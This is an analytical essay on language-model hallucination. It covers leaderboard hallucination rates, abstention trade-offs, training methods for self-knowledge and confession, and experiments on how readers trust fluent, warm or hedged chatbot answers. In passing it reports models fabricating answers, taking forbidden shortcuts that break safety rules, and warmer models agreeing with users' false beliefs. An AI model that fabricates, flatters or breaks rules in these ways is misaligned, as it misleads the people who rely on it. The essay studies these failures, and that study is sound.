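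Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Most models score lower on the new one, by two points on average, because the easy questions have been removed. Argon's net score instead rose from 42 to 46, and its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. Perhaps some of its answers on the old version were right but marked wrong because the questions were faulty, which would matter most for a model that makes few real errors.

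Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presented on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early December with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67). It declined the other 9% or got them partly right. Of the questions it didn't get fully right, it therefore answered about 57% wrongly (12 / (12 + 9)), which is its hallucination rate. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere between 51% and 63%.

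The most knowledgeable model on the list still guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it has far fewer of those questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Argon, has a much lower hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% accuracy and a rate of 11% at high effort, a setting that lets the model reason for longer. At medium effort the rate is 4%, which *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The table below uses the high-effort result. Its wrong, declined and last columns are calculated, as is the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model.

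| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 18% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | about 4.5% | about 37.5% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

The last column is the one that matters to a reader who has an answer but can't check it. On these questions, about one in eight of Fable's answers is wrong, compared with one in 25 of Argon's, but Argon gives no full answer half the time.

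The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer loses one point, Fable scores 67 and Carbon about 54. With a three-point penalty they are almost level, with Fable at 43 and Carbon at 44.5. With a nine-point penalty, Argon comes first with 30, Carbon scores about 18, and Fable falls to −29. Fable might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated such a large penalty, but the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested this way adjusted far too little.

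### Why a tiny model can have a low rate

LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 8%. In an earlier snapshot, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first with 1%. These models have not solved a problem that Fable still has. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, and one that knows almost nothing gives up few correct answers by declining.

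A model with a low rate can still give mostly false answers. In November 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so more than half of its answers were false. GPT-6 Astra had nearly twice the rate on the same version of the test, yet under a quarter of its answers were false.

Under this formula, a model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model learns something. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Fable correctly answered one that it now declines. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but the number of questions it didn't answer correctly would drop from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

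This quirk affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which weights accuracy at 10% and the absence of hallucination at 5%. Fable's extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy but subtract about 0.14 for hallucination, lowering its overall score. The net score doesn't have this defect, because a right answer always raises it and a wrong one always lowers it.

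Even so, the weighting brings the index close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a prominent leaderboard that rewards models for not guessing. It has apparently affected the rankings. When Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the index in September, Artificial Analysis attributed Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance on multi-step tasks. It is not known whether Google trained the model with that ranking in mind.

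### How many right answers Gemini gives up

Carbon combines fairly high accuracy with a low hallucination rate. This would be a counterexample to the trade-off that Yona and colleagues describe only if Carbon doesn't withhold many right answers along with the wrong ones. Artificial Analysis let Carbon decline questions, so the number of declined questions it would have answered correctly has to be estimated.

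Suppose that Carbon would have got 65% right if forced to answer everything, about the same as Opus 5.5. Then, per 100 questions, declining lost it 7 of 65 right answers (11%) and avoided about 30 of 35 wrong ones (87%). Under the less favorable assumption that it would have got 79% right, like Fable, it lost 27% of its right answers and avoided 79% of the wrong ones.

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, avoiding 80% of the errors meant losing 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85. Even on the less favourable assumption, Carbon does about as well as a model with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they collected from earlier work. On the more favourable assumption, its AUROC would be around 0.95, provided its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width.

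This rough estimate ignores partly right answers and depends mostly on the assumption about how accurate Carbon would be if it had to answer every question. Running Carbon again with an instruction to answer every question would test that assumption directly. But unless Carbon knows considerably more than Fable, its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones is at least as good as the best that Yona and colleagues found in 2025 and early 2026, and possibly much better.

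The trade-off between getting more questions right and getting fewer wrong has become smaller, but it remains. No model on the leaderboard has both Fable's accuracy and Argon's low rate of wrong answers. Google's models also show the trade-off from one release to the next. Carbon gets ten more questions in 100 right than Argon, but it also gets about twice as many wrong.

Memorised questions probably don't explain the low rates. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of questions similar to the private ones, and across 86 models the scores on the two sets were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.991. It is harder to rule out the possibility, raised by Moran and Whiting, that a model declines the kinds of question language models generally get wrong, without detecting whether it has retained the answer. Someone asking about a minor mining statute would be equally well served either way,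 but the difference would show on a question that looks easy and whose answer the model hasn't retained.

### Longer reasoning and abstention

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues that found this made models worse at abstaining, perhaps because training rewards them for finishing with an answer.

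The late-2026 results are mixed. Carbon follows the old pattern, with a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. It got at least 45% of the questions right at medium effort, so it was wrong on at most about 2.3% of them, compared with about 4.5% at high effort. The longer reasoning therefore at least roughly doubled its errors, though it may also have added many right answers.

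Fable does not follow the pattern. For its three highest effort settings, Artificial Analysis lists accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79% and net scores of 64, 65 and 67. Subtracting each net score from the matching accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which is 13%, 13% and 12%. More reasoning brought a few more right answers and no more wrong ones, though differences this small could come from rounding.

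Neither comparison repeats the 2025 finding exactly, because both concern how long a model reasons, not whether it was trained to reason. They do suggest that the effect depends on how a developer trains the model. Results from two OpenAI reasoning models also suggest this, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than the older o4-mini.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Google has not explained how it lowered the rate, but published experiments give an idea of what training can do. One approach is to reward a model according to the confidence it states. The reward that Wu and colleagues used amounts to this:

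reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − outcome)²

Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared difference between that outcome and the model's stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer loses an average of 0.24 points to this penalty, which leaves 0.36. If it can instead state 80% confidence for half of its answers and 40% for the other half, and both figures are accurate, it averages 0.40. If it knew exactly which answers were right and stated 100% or 0% confidence accordingly, it would average 0.60.

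All three versions of the model are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, so the extra reward comes entirely from better discrimination between right and wrong answers. The method therefore rewards a model for using whatever signal it has, but can't create one. A low calibration error, like the one Wu and colleagues reported for their small model on SimpleQA, does not show that discrimination has improved.

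### Fine-tuning models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the University of Texas and the company Cognizant, aimed directly at discrimination, a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, they put each trivia question to a model in two separate conversations. In one it had to answer, and in the other it only had to say, yes or no, whether it knew the answer.

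They measured how well the second response predicted the first with a statistic from psychology:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model answers yes to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it answers yes to questions it gets wrong. The function z converts each rate into a distance along a bell curve. Sensitivity is the first distance minus the second, so a model can't gain by answering yes to everything. A sensitivity of 0 is chance, 1 is moderate and 2.5 is close to perfect. Based on the published figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered yes to about 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong. Its sensitivity is 1.01 − 0.06, or 0.95.

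The training method does not use the usual gradient calculations. Park and colleagues made many copies of a model, added random noise to the parameters of each, scored the copies, and moved the original's parameters towards those of the copies that did best. For each question, a copy earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly predicting beforehand whether it knew the answer. They included the point for right answers because a model rewarded only for its predictions could get full marks by answering every question wrongly and saying each time that it didn't know.

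| Model | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Wrong when it said it knew | Right when it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.94 | 85% | 12% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 93% | 7% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | 93% | 4% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before training | 0.20 | 43% | 54% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after | 0.93 | 42% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 0.29 | 36% | 54% | 33% |
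| Qwen2.5 3B, after | 1.02 | 51% | 30% | 31% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model is the clearest case of a model becoming more reliable without learning more. Its accuracy hardly changed, but it became better at identifying which questions it could answer. On this measure it matched GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with half their accuracy. When the commercial models reported not knowing an answer, they usually got it right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported not knowing 18% of the answers, then got 82% of those questions right.

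Park and colleagues also checked whether the training had only taught models to recognise familiar subjects. They taught a model a set of invented facts, then trained it to assess itself on ordinary trivia. It became better at recognising which invented facts it had learned, although the self-assessment training included none of them. The improvement also carried over to other question sets and other languages.

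This is good evidence that small models contain information about their own knowledge that ordinary training leaves unused, and it suggests that awareness can be improved. It is weaker evidence that awareness can become good enough. All five models that Park and colleagues trained finished with a sensitivity between 0.89 and 1.02. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a sensitivity of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, near the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues consider insufficient. And if the training mainly teaches a model to detect how concentrated its own probabilities are, as Yax and colleagues found with a different method, it will not help with an error that the model makes every time.

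### Training models to confess

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried confession training, in which a model reports on its own behavior afterwards. It worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations.

Admitting a forbidden shortcut takes different information from admitting a fabricated answer. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut has usually read the rule and written the steps that break it, so everything it needs for an honest report is already in the text it is working from. When a model makes up "431" as the volume number of a case, nothing in the text shows that the number was one of fifty candidates. To report the guess, the model would have to recover that fact from its internal state.

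Yona and colleagues infer that models lack the information needed to tell when they do not know an answer, but the results of Park and colleagues suggest that some of it is there. Those results also show that admissions of ignorance based on it would be unreliable. After training, Qwen2.5 3B said it did not know the answer to about 69% of the questions it got wrong, but also to about 30% of those it got right.

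## How readers respond to fluent text and to stated doubt

Even warnings as unreliable as those from the trained Qwen2.5 3B could help a reader, because they appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones. But the reader has to notice the warning, give it roughly the right weight and act on it. The reader also has to cope with wrong answers that have no warning and look exactly like right ones.

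### Why detail and polish normally count as evidence

People often can't check what someone tells them, so they judge it partly by how the person says it. Suppose a lawyer asks a colleague for a case on spoiled cargo. A colleague who knows one may well give the parties, volume, page and year. One who doesn't will probably say something vague about the Seventh Circuit, because giving a full citation would mean deliberately making one up and looking terrible when someone looked it up.

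To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of a lawyer's colleagues know a relevant case. Those who know one give a complete citation 80% of the time, and those who don't give one 2% of the time. If a colleague gives her a complete citation, she can be about 98% sure that the colleague knows the case (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01)). Suppose she then asks a model that has retained a relevant case half the time. It gives a complete citation 99% of the time when it has retained one and 95% of the time when it hasn't. The same calculation gives 51%, barely more than the 50% she started with, because the model produces equally detailed citations almost as often when it hasn't retained a case.

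Readers can take fluent writing as a sign of knowledge because people who write easily about a subject have usually spent time on it, while those who haven't tend to misuse its vocabulary or hesitate. But a language model writes a wrong number as smoothly as a right one. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, one of the researchers behind the term "epistemia" applies it to readers who accept plausible language as a substitute for truth.

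Believing a chatbot is often reasonable, since most of what it writes about well-documented subjects is accurate. But neither detail nor polish helps a reader find the errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) adds that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, while people miss plausible but false citations and errors in mostly correct summaries. If newer models mainly make fewer obvious errors, the remaining ones will be rarer but harder to spot.

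### Automation bias in experts and novices

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied people's tendency to accept the output of automated aids, such as those in aircraft cockpits. They distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it, as Schwartz did when he kept *Varghese* in the brief after failing to find the case. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a lawyer relies on an overruled case because her software didn't flag it.

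Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation bias in 2010 and found that it affects experts too. Expertise helps people recognise an error when they check, but automation bias affects whether they check at all, and they scrutinise a machine less as they come to trust it. An experienced lawyer could see that the reasoning in *Varghese* makes no sense, but only if she read it.

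Novices may look closely at an answer and still not see the error. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 inexperienced medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the accuracy of their diagnoses, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The correct explanations may still have helped a little, since a trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit. But if the harm is larger than the benefit, a tool for novices has to be right much more often than wrong to help them on balance.

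### Fluent and wrong against curt and right

In a study by communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

That tie means that good style made up for false content, which could happen whether both mattered a lot or both mattered little. It doesn't mean that readers ignored accuracy, because if they had cared only about style, the eloquent system should have come out ahead.

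### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that measured what people do with an answer, which ratings don't show. All 3,132 participants were asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Only some could consult a chatbot.

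The researchers picked questions that the chatbot's model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Film details this small rarely appear in online text, so a model trained mostly on such text has little information about them and makes up an answer. Three stronger models they tried were often right on five of the questions, but all three failed on the sixth, which asks what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong answers but can't be used to estimate how often chatbots give them.

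In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The live chatbot had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with its saved answers. This time the rates were 44% for people without the answers and 3% for people with them.

In the next three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. This scoring matches the proposal by Kalai and colleagues for language models, with a stated penalty of one point. The next table shows the results of the fourth of the five experiments, in which participants playing for money saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. The last column is calculated from the other two.

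| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Chatbot, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No chatbot, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Chatbot, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People were more careful when money was at stake, but not nearly careful enough. Under the payment rule, people without the chatbot would lose an average of 3 cents over the six questions and people with it would lose 36 cents, while anyone who answered "I don't know" to all six would lose nothing. When the stated penalty was high, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also scored worse than they would have by answering no questions.

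The money raised people's willingness to decline by similar amounts with and without the chatbot, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the chatbot to weaken the effect. With the money, participants also asked for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. This fits a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that people who are accountable for accuracy rely less on automated aids. In Marcoccia and colleagues' final experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the results hardly changed.

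Only one experiment asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the chatbot or money, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right. With the chatbot, confidence rose to 75.9 while the share of right answers fell to 10%. Confidence on such a scale isn't strictly a probability, but people working alone seem to have had a good idea of how little they knew, and using the chatbot removed that awareness. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* sets the rise in confidence beside a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but those figures come from different experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, the share of declined questions started lower and fell from 17% to 1%. It possibly started lower because asking people for their confidence encouraged them to guess.

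Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible reliance on a good tool can't explain these results, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and a person who has found chatbots mostly right and can't remember the colour of a turtle has some reason to take the answer. The fall in right answers is harder to excuse, because some people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out. People usually make the opposite mistake, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion even when going further would make them more accurate.

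The experiments do not show whether people would be as unwilling to decline if the chatbot were usually right. In ordinary use, not declining would often be the better choice, though it would lead to mistakes on the occasional question where the chatbot was wrong. The researchers also did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

### Conversational style and verification buttons

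A chatbot's conversational style can add to the effect of its fluency. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. The researchers attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and have no capacity for subjective judgement.

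The experiment also varied the means of checking. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a second had to click a verification button before continuing, a third could click one if they wished, and a fourth had neither icon nor button. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

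People who choose to click an optional button may already be more sceptical, which would exaggerate the button's effect. Requiring the click is a fairer test because it removes that choice. But all the information in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether checking also makes people trust correct answers more. The button might instead lower trust in all answers, as a more effective disclaimer would.

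An optional fact-checking button also does not help people who never use it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people searching for information with a chatbot kept relying on it even when they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked and others never did, and the difference came from the users' own characteristics. If a company reports that users check half of all answers, some users may therefore be checking every answer and others none.

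Yazan and colleagues also found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2026) found that training models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice. The warmer models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, and their accuracy fell most when the user expressed sadness or other emotion. A developer who adds warmth for commercial reasons could therefore produce more errors and make users less likely to question them.

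Not every friendly feature has this effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and either a polite or a less polite chatbot, and found that people were less susceptible to the polite one's hallucinations. An assistant can be polite without being warm, which may explain the contrast.

### What readers do with a hedge

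If fluent wording raises people's confidence in wrong answers, wording that expresses doubt might lower it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. People generally overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

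In UC Irvine's (2025) account of the work, Steyvers describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what models know and what people think the models know. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in one answer and 50% in another but explains both in the same confident prose. A reader might give both 85%. That reader is too confident on average, which is the first gap, and can't tell which answer is more likely to be right, which is the second.

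When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence in its answers, both gaps narrowed. This is good evidence that readers can use such wording, called faithful uncertainty, when they get it. The researchers did the matching, though, so the experiment does not show that models can do it, and current models do it badly on their own.

The wording of a hedge also matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more answers right. They seem to have done better because they rejected more of the wrong answers, although they still accepted some. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker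 effects that were not statistically significant.

*Relying on the Unreliable*, another study from 2024, measured how many people relied on an answer after each of several dozen opening phrases. These are some of the results from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024):

| Opening phrase | Share of readers who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
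| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 readers per phrase, so the smaller differences mean little, but the large ones are informative. Someone who is 95% confident can truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure", but almost nobody relied on an answer that began that way and continued with "maybe". "I believe it's" is also literally a hedge, yet most readers relied on it. A model could choose words that describe its confidence accurately and still mislead, because readers react to a phrase more or less strongly than its literal meaning warrants.

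*Rel-A.I.* (2024) asked whether people rely more on a moderately confident answer when the model is usually hesitant, and found that reliance depends on more than the wording. A developer who defines "fairly sure" for one product therefore can't assume that readers will interpret it the same way in another.

A developer may also lose users if its chatbot hedges. In an experiment at Aalborg University in Denmark, people rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose a confident chatbot as their main source of information. But one participant immediately lost trust when the chatbot was too assertive, and another found it honest when it admitted being unsure. With only 24 participants, the study is better evidence of the variety of reactions than of how common each one is. Still, it gives some support to the commercial worry that training on users' approval will favour confidence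 over honesty.

### Disclaimers, and hedges that are too frequent or wrong

Many chatbots show a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice appears with every answer, it doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, 10% of the answers shown with the notice are wrong.

The notice may still correct a reader's general impression. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 99% of the time and learns that the figure is 90% will be better calibrated, but no better at identifying which answers are wrong. The notice also works only if people see and believe it, and Liao and Sundar's small icon evidently fell short. More explicit warnings can do better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that telling people about an AI's biases and errors reduced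 its influence on their decisions. Unlike a general notice, information about a known bias gives people some idea of which recommendations to doubt. A warning that only lowers overall trust will also lead people to reject good advice.

The next table uses invented figures to show how the value of hedging depends on which answers the model hedges. In the first three rows, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, while in the last row only 10 are.

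| Hedging policy | Answers with a hedge | Wrong, among hedged answers | Wrong, among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on every answer | 1,000 | 10% | none left |
| Hedges 60% of wrong answers, 10% of right ones | 150 | 40% | 4.7% |
| Hedges 90% of wrong answers, 80% of right ones | 810 | 11% | 5.3% |
| As in the second row, but a more accurate model | 105 | 6% | 0.4% |

The second policy corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, around the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues collected. A reader who looks up the 150 hedged answers will find 60 errors, which makes the checking worthwhile. The third policy hedges more of the errors, but the reader has to look up 810 answers to find 90 of them. Most people would soon stop checking, and would be right to ignore the hedges.

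In the last row, the model hedges as selectively as in the second but makes far fewer errors, so only about one in 17 of its hedged answers is wrong. A reader who checks a few, finds them all correct and concludes that the model hedges too much will start to ignore its hedges, even though these distinguish wrong answers from right ones as well as before. Developers will see this problem more often as their models become more accurate.

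A missing hedge can do harm too. Under the second policy, 40 wrong answers carry no hedge, and a reader who has learned that the model flags doubtful answers may take the lack of a hedge as a sign that an answer is right. Unhedged answers are wrong less often under selective hedging (4.7% instead of 10%), but the reader's trust in them could easily rise by more than that improvement justifies. Nearly all the errors that the model repeats with full internal confidence will be among these 40.

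### Readers who cannot check

So far a hedge has been useful mainly because it helps readers see what to look up. Many people who ask a chatbot medical, legal or financial questions have no source to check the answer against, or wouldn't understand what they found, so a hedge can only change whether they act on the answer.

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, the 590 least certain answers out of 1,000 included 390 right and 200 wrong. If the model introduced all of them with "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" and readers behaved as they did in *Relying on the Unreliable*, they would act on about 16 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, which is almost the same as if the model had declined to answer. If the model wrote "I'm pretty sure it's", they would act on about 203 right answers and 104 wrong ones. Readers' behaviour in a simple experiment won't carry over exactly, but the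 choice of phrase would determine how many errors reach people who can't catch them. By choosing the phrase, the deployer sets a threshold for which answers readers act on, even if unintentionally, and should base it on the harm a wrong answer would do.

A deployer also cannot rely on users to judge when they need help. Users would have to recognise the gaps in their own knowledge, and the participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment lost much of their awareness of those gaps once a chatbot had answered. Even before a chatbot answers, people do not always judge their knowledge well. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon asked people and four language models to predict how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions, and that both the people and the models tended to be overconfident.

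Nearly everyone can consult a second chatbot. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may be because careful people are more likely to do so. Disagreement between two models is a useful warning, as with the three different expansions of "PGGB". Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models learn from much the same text and tend to fail on the same questions.

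Checks that run before the user sees the answer don't depend on the user. Software can look up claims that are listed in a register, such as case citations, and remove any that have no match. For other claims, a deployer can have the model decline or refer the person to a human when an error would be serious and the model's confidence is low. This will withhold some correct answers from people who have few other sources. A tenant who gets no answer about an eviction deadline may miss it, just like one who gets the wrong date, so a refusal has to include another source of help.

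Microsoft warns in its design guidance that measures against overreliance can backfire, and it advises developers to test them with a system's actual users. Such a test has to count both the false answers users act on and the true answers they reject. Suppose a company shows users 500 answers, 50 of them false, and they act on 45 of the false answers and reject 20 of the true ones. After the company adds hedges, users act on 15 false answers and reject 150 true ones. Users now act on 30 fewer false answers but reject 130 more true ones, which would be worthwhile if the answers were about drug doses but not if they were about film trivia.
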